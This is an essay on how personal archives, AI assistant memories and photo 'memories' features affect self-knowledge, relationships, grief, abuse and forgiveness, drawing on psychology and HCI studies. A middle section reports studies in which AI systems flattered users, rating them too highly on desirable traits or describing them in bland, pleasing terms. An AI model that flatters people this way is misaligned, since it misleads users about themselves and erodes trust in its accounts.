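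A memory may keep some of its influence even after evidence persuades someone that it is false. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022) studied people who had realised that one of their memories was false. These memories could still help or harm them.

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and Marshall, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly with AI. Twenty employees of one organisation filled in a questionnaire about how they communicate, with items such as "I always have a lot to say". A language model rated them on the same items, using their meeting transcripts and group chats. Participants then saw both sets of ratings side by side, with short extracts from their own conversations as evidence. They used the extracts to find mistakes in the model's ratings, but also to revise some of their own.

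So people sometimes change their minds about themselves when they see the evidence. But whether somebody talks a lot in meetings is a low-stakes question, and the study does not show how people would respond to proof that they had been cruel to a sister. There is little evidence that records prevent people from revising their life stories. More plausibly, records make some revisions harder, especially when another person selects them, as Spitz's imaginary critic did.

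### What a record can restore

Burkell accepts that records have benefits, including the correction of harmful mistakes. One study cited in *Remembering Me* found that inactive adults with diabetes overestimated how much they exercised. A step counter that corrected their estimates could be good for their health. *Mnemic neglect* (Sedikides, 2016) describes a selective amnesia for one's own faults and notes that other people's opinions do not always support a person's favourable view of themselves. A man who sincerely remembers being reasonable throughout a quarrel might discover from his own emails that he was not.

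Records could also show people how much they have improved, but if people exaggerate how bad they used to be, as temporal self-appraisal theory suggests, an accurate record will on average show them less progress than they expected. Somebody who has improved without noticing would find it more encouraging. A person can also review the same memories to good or bad effect. Looking back can help people find meaning in their lives, but for those with depression or post-traumatic stress it can become painful rumination (Bluck, 2017).

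The case for keeping records is strongest when memory fails. Families and researchers describe Alzheimer's disease as a loss of self. Pictures helped Mrs B remember her outings, so records may restore some of what people with the disease have lost.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that an external record can be part of a person's memory. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's who uses a notebook to record whatever he learns. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as biological memory does for Inga, so Otto knows the address even before he looks. They based this on the fact that Otto always has the notebook with him, can use it easily, and trusts what it contains. He had also accepted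 each entry as true when he wrote it, though they were less sure that this was essential.

An archive with a good assistant is at least as easy to use as Otto's notebook. If Clark and Chalmers are right, destroying someone's archive is closer to injuring them than to taking their property, which would help explain why one of the MyLifeBits team was so upset about losing four months of web pages. But their view does not imply that people should keep everything, since biological memory is part of the mind and it forgets constantly. Their view also fits some parts of an archive better than others, because people accepted what they wrote in their own emails, at least when they sent them, but may never have seen what an assistant concluded from those emails.

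### An account of the user, by the assistant

In 2016, Burkell worried about a mass of records that somebody would have to turn into a story. An AI assistant can now write that story on request. The April 2025 notice announcing ChatGPT's expanded memory, which Gaertner reproduces, offered users the sample request "Describe me based on our chats".

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories that ChatGPT saves about its users. The study used chat histories that 80 users had requested under European privacy law and donated to research. These contained 2,050 saved memories, 96% of which ChatGPT had saved without the user asking. About half recorded something psychological, most often a wish or a goal. One entry stated that the user had a fear of failure, "particularly related to making major career decisions".

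Most of the entries were faithful to the conversations. An AI judge rated 77% as direct statements or fair paraphrases of what the user had said, and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak or no support for the other 9%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to. In one error, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party.

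People say such things to get a playlist, not to describe themselves, and unlike diarists, many do not expect a record to be kept. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group believed that an assistant's memory lasted only as long as one conversation.

### How people react to their profiles

People are usually interested to see what an AI tool infers about them from their records. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories. Such a tool might infer, for example, that someone who asks for help with a sick note feels under pressure at work. Each participant rated about twelve conclusions, half of which they chose themselves and half of which the tool had ranked as most sensitive.

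Participants judged 77% of the 215 conclusions accurate and rated their comfort at 4 out of 5 on average. One participant compared the experience to reading a journal and said it revealed patterns that the chat logs alone would not have shown. These findings give some support to Bell and Gemmell's hope that records would lead to self-knowledge.

But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Some of these conclusions were true. One woman read that she had persevered while caring for someone and taking demanding courses, and said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles". Another 22 conclusions were uncomfortable and inaccurate. The tool had mistaken details in a job advertisement for facts about the applicant who pasted it in, and a single request for a habit. Participants were least comfortable with conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising,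 which had an average comfort rating of 1.7.

People had similar complaints about the memories ChatGPT saves about them. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), fourteen people reviewed theirs and found them generally accurate, but several noticed entries that were out of date or came from a one-off chat that meant little to them.

A profile can also be too convincing. In Yun, Su and Wang's *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 people texted a chatbot for a month and then spent two hours examining an AI system's account of their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. But compared with a standard questionnaire, the system overestimated how much participants valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Some objected that it had reduced them to a stereotype or made too much of whatever they happened to mention.

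A person's agreement with a profile of themselves is weak evidence that the profile is right. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, and most of them thought it described them well. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor, describes receiving a year-end summary of 909 ChatGPT conversations, with a picture of a stethoscope, a drum and a mug of peppermint tea. Blashki found it accurate, but was later troubled by having accepted it without question, "as though it were a considered verdict".

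Flattery probably makes such acceptance easier. The model in Shang and colleagues' study consistently rated people too highly on desirable traits. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) recounts how a blogger named Chandler asked ChatGPT to describe him, and it called him eloquent, reflective and intellectually curious. He thought the description "sounded like me without being about me". *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which tests AI summaries on 163 life-story interviews from McAdams's research, includes a similarly bland sample. A small model called one woman's story "heartfelt" and listed themes such as family, hard work, determination and gratitude, which would fit thousands of other lives.

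If people accept such accounts, their own stories may become kinder and more alike. This is speculation, because these studies recorded people's reactions but did not check months later whether their views of themselves had changed. Participants in *Rewriting the Self* (2026) read AI rewrites of their own troubled thoughts and often felt that the words came from an alternative version of themselves. Some found this other self inspiring, while others felt cut off from it.

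The reports closest to Burkell's fear come from people who use AI companions. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight of them about what their companions remembered. One said, "Even when I express myself openly, he still thinks I am very guarded." Another, who was sometimes outgoing, found that the companion treated them as introverted in every situation, though correcting it could help. A third wanted the software to keep a passing mood for a week at most. These users had no trouble revising their own stories, but their companions went on treating them as the people they had been. A friend with an old impression might do the same, but would usually have seen them in other company.

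### Edited photographs and false memories

People tend to treat a photograph as proof, while they see a description as open to argument. Many phones now use AI to remove a stranger from the background or combine the best parts of several shots, so a sister who frowned through most of a family dinner may be smiling in the only picture anyone keeps.

In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested how altered pictures affect memory. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, the psychologist best known for showing that people can come to remember things that never happened. The researchers showed 200 people 24 images, including a wedding and holiday views, for two minutes. The participants played Pac-Man for two minutes, then saw a second set of images, which differed between four groups of 50. For two of the groups, AI had altered 12 of the images, such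 as by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. For two groups, AI also turned the images into five-second videos. Everyone then answered questions about the original images, such as whether the bride had been smiling.

| What the group saw second | Average false memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original images again | 2.27 |
| AI videos of the original images | 2.84 |
| AI-edited images | 3.77 |
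| AI videos of the edited images | 4.64 |

People who saw videos made from edited images had about twice as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were 19% more confident in them. The small increase from animating unaltered images could be due to chance.

The participants were remembering stock pictures they had seen a few minutes earlier. People might be harder to fool about their own weddings, where they have other memories to draw on. But years usually pass before people look back at a family photograph, and by then the other memories may have faded. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers showed people a fake photograph from their childhood and had them imagine the scene over three interviews. Half of them developed at least a partial memory of the fake event.

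If Clark and Chalmers are right that a trusted record can be part of memory, software that improves such a record edits the memory directly. The defence that an archive corrects self-deception also depends on the archive being accurate. Warning labels may not be enough to protect people, since every group in the experiment saw its second set of pictures labelled as enhanced. No group saw them without the label, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. If a phone saves only the improved version, its owner has no way to find out what the sister's face looked like.

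## What happens when software brings up the past unasked?

Facebook, Apple and Google have all built features that show people "memories" from their own photos and posts, with software choosing which ones appear and when. Hundreds of millions of people have used Facebook's version alone, so there is far more experience with unrequested reminders from these features than from AI assistants.

In December 2014 Facebook was promoting Year in Review, which made a person's posts into an album to share with friends. The software favoured posts with the most reactions, according to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014), and the default caption began "It's been a great year!" Eric Meyer, a web designer, decided not to make an album. His daughter Rebecca had died that June, on her sixth birthday, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes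 'Year in Review' app* (2014). On Christmas Eve Facebook still showed him an advertisement for the feature, with a picture of Rebecca and the words "Eric, here's what your year looked like!"

Meyer described this the same day in *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty* (2014). The advertisement kept coming back with new party backgrounds, and he thought few people would find the menu that hid it. He did not accuse anyone of malice. He wrote that the code worked well for most people, but that software cannot easily tell whether a picture has many likes because it is funny or because it is heartbreaking. He proposed two simple changes: Facebook could leave the picture out until it was sure the person wanted to see it, and it could ask people whether they would like a preview and respect a "no".

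Other people wrote about their own losses under Meyer's post. One kept seeing a photo of their late parents at a party, and called it "A picture I want to keep, when I want to go looking for it." Another's album began and ended with pictures of their father, who had died that year. It hurt, but they shared it as an honest account of the year. A third, whose mother had died in February, got an album that started in the spring, as if Facebook had erased the death. These commenters are not a representative sample, but even these few wanted quite different things from the same software.

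### What Facebook changed

*Here's why Facebook needed to tweak its On This Day feature* (The Washington Post, 2015) recounts that Facebook apologised to Meyer and others. In March 2015 the company launched On This Day, which shows people what they posted on the same date in earlier years. That October, Facebook let users list people and dates they did not want to see there (The Next Web, 2015). *Facebook filters out 'bad memories' from 2015's Year in Review* (Horgen, 2015) reports that the 2015 review left out former relationships and memorialised pages, the accounts of people who have died. The rule about memorialised pages would probably not have helped Meyer, since a six-year-old is too young to have an account.

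Facebook's *Engineering for nostalgia* (2016) describes the system a few months later. Automatic filters removed former partners and blocked people from the memories that Facebook put in the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site. If someone dismissed a memory, the software did not show it again. A machine-learning model then ranked the remaining memories using the person's age and country, how old the post was, what image recognition found in the photo, and which earlier memories the person had shared or dismissed. People who dismissed many memories saw fewer.

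All of these measures suppress the post but leave it where it was. They also depend on someone having already blocked a person, changed a relationship status or dismissed a picture. A dismissal reaches the model only after the picture has upset somebody. Facebook conceded that it could not predict how a person would react to a particular post years later.

*Facebook memories* (Konrad, 2017) describes how Artie Konrad, a researcher at the company, asked users to sort their memories into themes and rate how much they enjoyed them. Users most enjoyed family pictures, especially those of children, because they were delighted to see how much the children had grown. People were also more likely to share old posts containing words like "miss", as in "miss your face", than posts about food. The company began using these findings to rank memories. The findings are probably right on average, but a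 photo of a child hurt Meyer, and mourners also use the word "miss".

### How former partners got through

Even with the filters in place, people kept coming across their former partners on Facebook. Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, interviewed 19 American users, aged 19 to 46, for 30 to 90 minutes each. All had volunteered because something they saw about an ex on Facebook had upset them, so the study shows how such encounters happen but not how often.

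Ten of the 19 people had seen painful items in On This Day, often posts that would look happy to anyone else. It showed one man in the middle of a divorce an old message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. The News Feed had upset six people, for instance with an announcement of an ex's new relationship. Eleven had run into an ex in spaces they shared with mutual friends, such as groups and comment threads.

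Several had already taken steps to prevent this:

| What had happened first | What still appeared |
|---|---|
| A man deleted everything he could find about the relationship | Items in On This Day that had not been on his timeline |
| A woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends | Suggestions that she befriend relatives of his new girlfriend, and of the girlfriend's own wife |
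| A woman deleted or hid her photos of an ex | Photos of him on her family's pages |
| A man's ex-boyfriend unfriended him | The ex's comments under a mutual friend's picture |

Pinter and colleagues call the people and material around a couple the "social periphery". Facebook's controls dealt with the link between two people, but its software also followed links through in-laws, friends, events and photographs. If a friend posts a group photo without tagging the ex, a filter for the ex's name will miss it. Some people tried to clear the periphery by hand. When the woman in the third row of the table removed her name from her family's photos, her relatives asked why she was angry with them.

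Only four of the 19 used the unfriend or block features, and seven were still Facebook friends with their ex. Unfriending felt final to people who hoped to be friends again one day. The divorcing man learned during his interview that he could block his wife from On This Day, but he hesitated because it seemed like erasing 13 years that included good memories. He also wondered whether he would then have to block her aunt and uncle, whom he liked.

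Unprompted reminders can do more harm to people who have escaped violence. The University of Alberta's *Ghosts in the machine* (2023) reports on research by Nicolette Little, who interviewed Nyla, a woman who had been shown a photo of her former abuser by Facebook. "It felt like I couldn't get away," Nyla said. Little suggests making memories features easier to turn off. For a frightened person, turning them off is simpler than listing every name and date to avoid.

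Private archives can cause the same kind of distress. *What Does All This Data Mean for My Future Mood?* (Hollis, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2013 study by Corina Sas and Steve Whittaker in which people going through a breakup were upset when they stumbled on old texts, emails, posts and photos. An assistant connected to a mailbox can reach all of these, including messages from mutual friends.

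### Does looking back make people happier?

A series of experiments with a phone app called Echo contrasts with these cases. Ellen Isaacs, Konrad, Whittaker and others introduced the app in 2013. Users write a short entry about something that has just happened, rate how they feel about it from 1 to 9, and may add a photo. Days or weeks later, the app shows them the entry again and asks how they feel about it now.

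Human memory tends to improve the past, partly because bad feelings usually fade faster than good ones, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. Someone who reads exactly how angry they were might lose that benefit, so there was reason to expect that showing people their old entries would harm them. An article from the University of California, Santa Cruz describes an early trial in which 33 people used one of two versions of Echo for a month. Both groups made at least three entries a day, but only one saw old entries again. Well-being rose in both groups compared with people who reflected on emotionally neutral events, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

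Konrad, Isaacs and Whittaker (2016), in *Technology-Mediated Memory*, followed 64 users who made more than 3,200 entries and reflections in a month. Users again saw lasting benefits. When they reread bad events, they described them more positively than they had at first, so the record did not stop their feelings from softening. They had also described events favorably when they first recorded them, with a later reading in mind.

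The trial by Hollis and colleagues is the most informative because it separated good memories from bad ones and recording from rereading. The team randomly assigned 105 people, whose average age was 23, to four groups. Two groups could record only positive events, and two only negative ones. In each pair, one group just recorded, while the other also got entries back after one, two or three weeks. The app chose which entries to return and sent a notification, much as a memories feature does. Everybody filled in questionnaires before and after the 28-day trial.

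The positive groups did better than the negative groups on a broad measure of psychological well-being, which covers things like purpose in life and self-acceptance. They also did better on rumination, the habit of dwelling passively on bad feelings. The researchers report the size of each effect as partial eta squared:

partial η² = variation due to the difference ÷ (that variation + unexplained variation)

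This came to 0.08 for well-being and 0.04 for rumination. Put another way, the average changes in the two sets of groups differed by a little over half a standard deviation for well-being and about 0.4 standard deviations for rumination. The difference on a third scale, general happiness, could have been due to chance. Every group used the app, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gap came from good entries helping and how much from bad ones hurting.

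How bad the events were also mattered. Happiness scores rose among people who recorded mildly negative events but fell among those whose entries averaged 3 or below on the nine-point scale. Hollis and colleagues checked that this group had not started out unhappier, and concluded that something during the month made the difference. That could have been the app or the events themselves, since some participants recorded things like separating from a long-term partner, which would usually leave a person less happy a month later even without an app.

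Whittaker has said that people ask for only positive memories but need some negative ones to get the full benefit. This trial supports that claim only for memories of mild troubles. Its results are also hard to reconcile with many older studies in which writing about painful experiences improved people's well-being. Participants in the negative groups wrote more and analysed causes more, as people do in those studies, but this did not make them feel better.

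Seeing old entries again had no measurable benefit beyond that of writing them. The 2013 and 2016 Echo studies had found the same, so the benefit may come mostly from stopping twice a day to notice something good. A trial of this size could easily miss a small extra benefit from rereading, but the result gives little support to the idea that a feed of old photos makes people happier. Echo's users were students and other volunteers who reread entries no more than three weeks old, and some had worded them with rereading in mind. An assistant searching lifelong records could bring up a furious text from 2009 that its sender never meant to reread. The university's article also describes the app as meant for people who are basically mentally healthy.

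### The same photo in a different year

The message about the best husband is an example of what psychologists call a contamination sequence, in which something good turns bad because of later events. The reverse is called a redemption sequence. Konrad's example is a post about the first day in a new job, which collects cheerful comments but becomes unpleasant to see once the person has left. The post itself hasn't changed, so software can't detect that it has become unpleasant by analyzing the post alone.

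In 2013, the man would have enjoyed seeing a photo of himself and his sister on a beach in 2010. The same photo would have hurt him a year later, when they quarrelled after their father's funeral. Now that she has invited him to share a cottage, he might enjoy it again, or it might remind him of the lost years. To decide whether to show it, the software would need information about the quarrel, the invitation and how he feels about both.

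Software can use clues in the record to avoid showing painful pictures, but it will miss some. One commenter on Meyer's post suggested skipping any picture where at least a tenth of the comments contained words like "condolences". That would catch a photo posted to announce a death, but not one from a picnic the month before, whose comments are about the weather. A phone's photo library usually has no comments to check. According to a comment in the forum thread *Eternal Sunshine of the Monetized Ghost Life* (2021), Facebook, Google and Apple have trained their systems to keep photos of accidents and ambulances out of memories. This is weak evidence of what the companies do, but image recognition makes such a filter possible. It would still let through smiling pictures of someone who has since died.

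Overly broad filters can also remove things people value. In the same thread, a man who had been with his wife for more than 17 years said his phone was showing him a trip with an earlier girlfriend. He doubted he would press a "forget this person" button if he had one, because it was a nice trip and he still had his hair then.

Even a very accurate system will hurt many people if enough of them use it. Suppose 200 million people each see one memory, and the software chooses well 99.9% of the time. That leaves 200,000 people with something they would rather not have seen. Neither company researchers nor their critics have published an error rate to check this example against. Averages also don't show how uneven the effects are. Most users get a moment's pleasure from a good choice, while a bad one caused what Meyer went through on Christmas Eve.

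*Designing for the Bittersweet* (Lustig, Konrad and Brubaker, 2022) is about memories that are both painful and precious. It suggests that designers learn from objects with little or no technology, and study how people make sense of their feelings about the past. A box of letters in the attic is perhaps the simplest example. Its owner knows roughly what is inside and decides when to open it.

### An anniversary dinner after the divorce

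AI assistants have more information to work with than Facebook did in 2014. A model that can read a mailbox can recognise a letter of condolence or an email from a divorce lawyer, even if nobody updates a relationship status. But Venkatachary warns that Gemini "won't always know when a major change in your life has occurred", and gives the example of it suggesting an anniversary dinner for a partner the user has left.

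Software could suggest an anniversary dinner to someone who has divorced. The archive might contain nine years of bookings at the same restaurant and a calendar entry that repeats every June until somebody deletes it. The divorce might appear only in a few emails about legal matters that mention neither dinner nor June, so a search for dinner plans would find the bookings and miss the legal emails. Many people also share news of a divorce by phone or in person, and then the archive contains only a series of messages that stops.

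To prevent the mistake, the assistant may have to draw a conclusion the user never asked for. Google says Gemini aims not to make proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss such data if asked. A similar rule for marriages and deaths would spare users some unwelcome guesses, but it could also stop the assistant from working out that it should not mention the anniversary. The assistant could also guess wrong. If it mistook a brother's divorce for the user's own, it might silently drop a reminder the user was relying on.

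How software delivers a reminder may also matter. Meyer wrote that it would have been wrong for a person to show him Rebecca's face with that caption, but that it was "just unfortunate" when code did it. Some of the people Pinter and colleagues interviewed were less forgiving. One man could not understand why Facebook kept showing him an ex he had not contacted online in almost two years, and called it careless, as though someone there should have noticed. People will probably blame an assistant more if it chats like a friend and remembers their favourite restaurant.

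Others blamed themselves. One woman, who considered herself good with technology, had deleted what she did not want on Facebook. When her former wife appeared anyway, it "felt like a failure on my part". She could at least see which post it was. If an assistant mentions a former wife after the user has deleted every chat about her, the name might have come from an old email, a saved memory or a summary, and the user may not know where to look.

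## What do detailed records do to couples, families and friends?

Most of the people recorded in an archive are still in its owner's life. They and the owner have forgotten much of what they said to each other, and they misremember some of the rest in ways that may help them get along.

*Trust and Biased Memory of Transgressions in Romantic Relationships* (Luchies, Wieselquist and colleagues, 2013) examines how people remember the hurtful things their partners do. The first of its four studies recruited 69 first-year students who had been dating someone for 13 months on average. Every two weeks for six months, the students described anything upsetting their partner had done and rated from 1 to 7 how far they saw it as a betrayal, how far the partner had tried to make amends and how far they had forgiven it. Two weeks after each report, they reread their description and tried to recall their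 ratings.

In simplified form, the analysis was

recalled severity = *a* + *b*₁ × severity as first rated + *b*₂ × trust

Here *a* is a constant, and trust is the student's score on a questionnaire at the start of the study. If trust made no difference to memory, *b*₂ would be zero. The estimates were 0.71 for *b*₁ and −0.36 for *b*₂. So if two students had rated an incident equally badly, the one who trusted their partner more tended to remember it as less of a betrayal. More trusting students also remembered being more forgiving than their first ratings would predict, but trust made no clear difference to how they remembered the partner's amends.

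The other three studies also found kinder memories among people with more trust. One of them followed students after a speed-dating event and asked them to look back only three days. Researchers can't randomly assign people to trust their partners, so some other difference between more and less trusting people might explain the pattern. In the first study, Luchies and colleagues checked several possible explanations, including commitment, satisfaction and self-esteem, and the link with trust mostly remained.

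The students in the first study misremembered how they had felt about the incident just after rereading their own account of what happened, so an archive may disturb this sort of kindness less than one would expect.

### Marriages that seem to be getting better

Married people also misremember how their marriages have changed. *Memory Bias in Long-Term Close Relationships* (Karney and Coombs, 2000) compared wives' ratings of their marriages over 20 years with what the wives later remembered. The ratings fell, but at ten years the wives remembered the past as worse than they had rated it, so the present seemed like an improvement. At 20 years they still remembered the past too harshly, but saw it as much like the present.

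Benjamin Karney found something similar over a shorter period, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Way We Were — Maybe*. Every six months for two and a half years, newlyweds described recent changes in their relationship, and almost every time they reported stability or decline. At the end, they remembered improvement after every interval. *How To Have A Happy Marriage* (2018), a blog post, gives an example of this kind of error with figures from a book by the psychologist Eli Finkel. People's satisfaction had dropped from 5.8 to 5.4, but they remembered starting at 4.7, so they thought it had risen by 0.7 when it had fallen by 0.4. Karney and Bradbury (1997) cite a 40-year study of college men and their wives who recalled a dip followed by a recovery, although their reports at the time showed a steady decline.

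People sometimes remember a relationship as worse than it was. Luchies and colleagues describe a 1987 experiment in which people whose love had faded over two months remembered having loved their partner less at the start than they had said then. The psychologist Daniel Schacter writes in *The Seven Sins of Memory* (in a passage reprinted by the Latter-day Saint website FAIR) that men in Michigan whose marriages had become unhappy wrongly remembered the beginning as bad too. For couples like these, old messages would be evidence that they were once happy.

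Karney and Coombs suggest that misremembering may help to keep people satisfied. In their study, the size of a wife's kinder bias at ten years predicted how her satisfaction changed over the next ten. This finding is a correlation, and it held only among wives.

Other research suggests that the benefit depends on how bad the problems are. McNulty, O'Mara and Karney (2008), in *Evaluating Benevolent Cognitions as a Strategy of Relationship Maintenance*, followed 251 new marriages for four years. Some spouses explained away each other's faults, for instance by blaming traffic for a late arrival. This habit helped in healthier marriages. In more troubled ones, satisfaction fell more steeply among spouses who had the habit, because their problems got worse. *When Positive Processes Hurt Relationships*, which draws on four studies of newlyweds, reports that spouses with frequent and severe problems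 stayed more satisfied if they expected less and judged each other less kindly, partly because they then dealt with the problems.

These studies measured judgements, not memories, so they are indirect evidence about records. If the pattern also holds for memories, a record that contradicts a flattering memory will do the most harm to couples with small problems and may help those with serious ones.

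### Looking up the exact words

None of these couples had a searchable archive, so we can only infer how one would have affected them. The most obvious use is to settle disagreements. Advisory Board (2015) describes Joe Aulenbacher, who remembered telling his wife Carrie that he was going to buy two arcade machines as a package deal. She remembered that they had measured the den for one machine. The article also mentions a 1980s study in which couples disagreed about whether they had sex the night before.

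A text message about the machines would have ended the argument. But if the Aulenbachers only talked about them, their archive may contain just a receipt, which proves that Joe bought two machines but not that Carrie agreed to them. Their assistants may also return different messages, all genuine, if Joe searches for the package deal and Carrie for the measurements. They would do better to agree on a question and then read the messages themselves.

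A record does not always change how the past feels, either. Jason Whiting, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, describes a study by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. The day after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Neisser had 106 students write down where they were when they heard the news, and three years later he asked them again. More than 90% of the accounts had changed, and about half were wrong in at least two thirds of their details. When one student saw her first account, she recognised her handwriting but not the memory it described.

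A husband who sees his own old message might react the same way, accepting that he wrote it but still feeling sure he meant something else. Even so, finding himself wrong a few times about arcade machines could make him slower to call his wife a liar. Whiting argues that a spouse who remembers an event differently is probably not lying. Simpson, Rholes and Winterheld (2010), in *Attachment Working Models Twist Memories of Relationship Events*, found that people can't reliably remember even their own part in an argument. Couples discussed two conflicts on video, and a week later some partners remembered being more or less supportive than they had reported on the day. Which way they erred depended on how comfortable they were with closeness and how upset they had been.

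An archive also makes it easy to count a partner's faults. Suppose a woman asks how often her husband was late this year, and the assistant finds 30 messages in which he says he is running late. If they arranged to meet 200 times, he was late 15% of the time. But hardly anyone sends a message to say they are on time, so the archive has almost no record of the other 170 meetings, and an accurate count of his late arrivals gives her the wrong impression. It also makes her more likely to see lateness as part of his character, the habit of mind that Finkel links to deteriorating relationships.

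The objection is much weaker if the 30 messages are threats. The number of evenings without one then hardly matters, and the count may show a pattern that she had been excusing one incident at a time.

People could also use an archive to prepare for a confrontation. Before raising the old loan with his sister, a man might ask his assistant for everything she has written about it. He could discover that he had the amount wrong, or that he did promise to pay by Christmas. Or he could arrive with a page of her worst sentences from 2014, while she has prepared nothing and mainly remembers apologising in a phone call that isn't in the archive.

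Preparing with software may also replace talking to other people. At the same symposium as Karney, the psychologist John Skowronski reported that the feelings attached to a bad event fade more when people talk about it with others, and more still when they talk to many people rather than a few. Somebody who goes over a grievance only with an assistant might miss some of that relief. This is a guess, because Skowronski studied conversations between people, but researchers could test it.

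### When somebody denies what happened

The best argument for keeping exact records is that they help people when someone close to them denies what happened. Suppose a woman's partner threatens her by text, and a month later tells her she imagined it. The dated message lets her trust her own memory and helps her convince her sister, a doctor or the police. Old letters can do the same for an adult whose family insists that their father never drank. In such cases, forgetting mostly benefits the person who did the harm.

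The memory research strengthens this argument. If trust softens people's memories of what a partner did, a person who still trusts an abusive partner may underestimate how bad the abuse has been. But the students in Luchies and colleagues' studies described ordinary upsets in dating relationships, and people may remember violence quite differently.

AI search could be especially useful for showing a pattern of abuse. In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship has been a crime since 2015, but only if it is repeated or continuous. Many of the relevant messages look harmless one at a time, such as those asking where the victim is or to see a receipt. An assistant could gather several years of these messages in minutes and spare the victim from rereading everything else her abuser wrote. She would still need the originals, because he could use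 one wrong date in a summary to challenge her account.

Her position is also a reason to be careful with features meant to help couples move on. Software that deleted old quarrels after five years might help most families, but it would destroy her evidence. Suppressing the messages instead of deleting them would keep them out of her sight until she wanted them.

### A partner with the passcode

An archive that protects a victim of abuse becomes dangerous if her partner can open it. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) drew on accounts from 89 people, both survivors of abuse and professionals who work with them, and found that many abusers needed no technical skill. An abuser often used the phone or account in the ordinary way, with a password that he already knew or had forced the victim to reveal.

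Until recently, a man with his partner's passcode had to scroll through thousands of messages to learn anything. With an assistant connected to the same accounts, he could ask whether she is planning to leave. The answer might draw on a search for bus times, a friend's offer of a spare room and an appointment with a solicitor, none of which he would have thought to look for. Deleting the friend's message may not hide her plan, because the assistants in the MemCut tests could often work out a deleted secret from what remained. If she deleted everything, the empty history could itself make him suspicious.

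A Mac's passcode can now unlock a searchable record of what its user has done on it. On 13 August 2026 OpenAI launched Computer History, a feature of its Mac app that logs clicks, typing and switches between apps, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*. The software turns this activity into memories and a timeline that the user can ask about in plain language. 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle* reports that the feature takes no screenshots and records no sound. It keeps the log of events for up to 48 hours, but the memories stay on the Mac as plain text files until someone deletes them.

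The feature is off by default, and users can read each entry, open the memory files and erase the last hour or day. These controls are sensible when only the owner uses the computer. Anyone else who could unlock it would presumably have the same controls and might turn the feature on. Many happy couples share passcodes as a sign of trust. They often don't consider that the passcode may now also open an assistant that has read everything.

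### The people who did not agree

The friends, relatives and former partners who appear in someone's records and photo memories never agreed to be searchable. They may have legal claims, but they usually don't know there is anything to object to.

In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras* (2014), Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues had 36 people wear a camera for a week. The wearers worried about bystanders' privacy but reported almost no objections from them. The bystanders may not have minded, may not have noticed, or may have been too polite to object.

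*In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) reports interviews with 31 people in cafés who had been near someone wearing such a device. Most were indifferent or negative, and some wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording. A friend describing her divorce has more to lose from a recording than these strangers did, and it is harder for her to say no because refusing may sound like an accusation.

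Newer wearables record speech, which is more revealing than a picture of a café and much easier to search. A start-up called Bee made a wristband that listens to its wearer's conversations and summarises them, and another, Limitless, made a recording pendant. Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, and Meta bought Limitless that December. Wearers could read the new owner's terms and stop using the device, but the people they had been talking to had never agreed to any terms, and many would not have known which company held their words even before the sale.

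OpenAI has addressed the problem by recommending that people pause Computer History while communicating with others who have not expressly consented, according to 9to5Mac. This is a stricter standard than most people apply to their own phones, even though the tool does not record sound. It is also hard to follow, because people use computers so much to write to each other. A man who took it literally would have to pause the tool or get his sister's consent before answering her email about the cottage, and she could not tell whether he had paused it.

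## Does forgiveness need forgetting?

The man whose sister has offered to share a holiday cottage may want to forgive what she wrote after their father's funeral, but her emails from 2014 are still in his archive. People have long advised each other to forgive and forget, as though the two went together. If they do, an archive that keeps every quarrel could make forgiving harder.

The saying "forgive and forget" could mean that forgiving requires forgetting, because a person who remembers an injury can always become angry about it again. It could also mean only that people find an injury easier to forget after they forgive it. On a rival view, forgiving changes how a person feels about an injury and leaves the facts in memory. Suppose a man has old emails that record how his sister hurt him. They are an obstacle to forgiving her if he must forget the injury, but he can forgive her and keep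 them if only his feelings must change.

### Forgiving what one remembers

Many philosophers think that a person who has completely forgotten an injury has nothing left to forgive. Crystal L'Hote imagines Sylvia, who remembered five years ago what Claude did to her and has not thought of it since. L'Hote argues that if Sylvia feels more kindly towards Claude today, she has not forgiven him, because her memory of the wrong played no part in the change. Forgiveness can't be based on a false memory either, since nobody can forgive Claude for something he didn't do. Likewise, a person whose assistant had blamed the wrong relative for a message could not forgive that relative for it.

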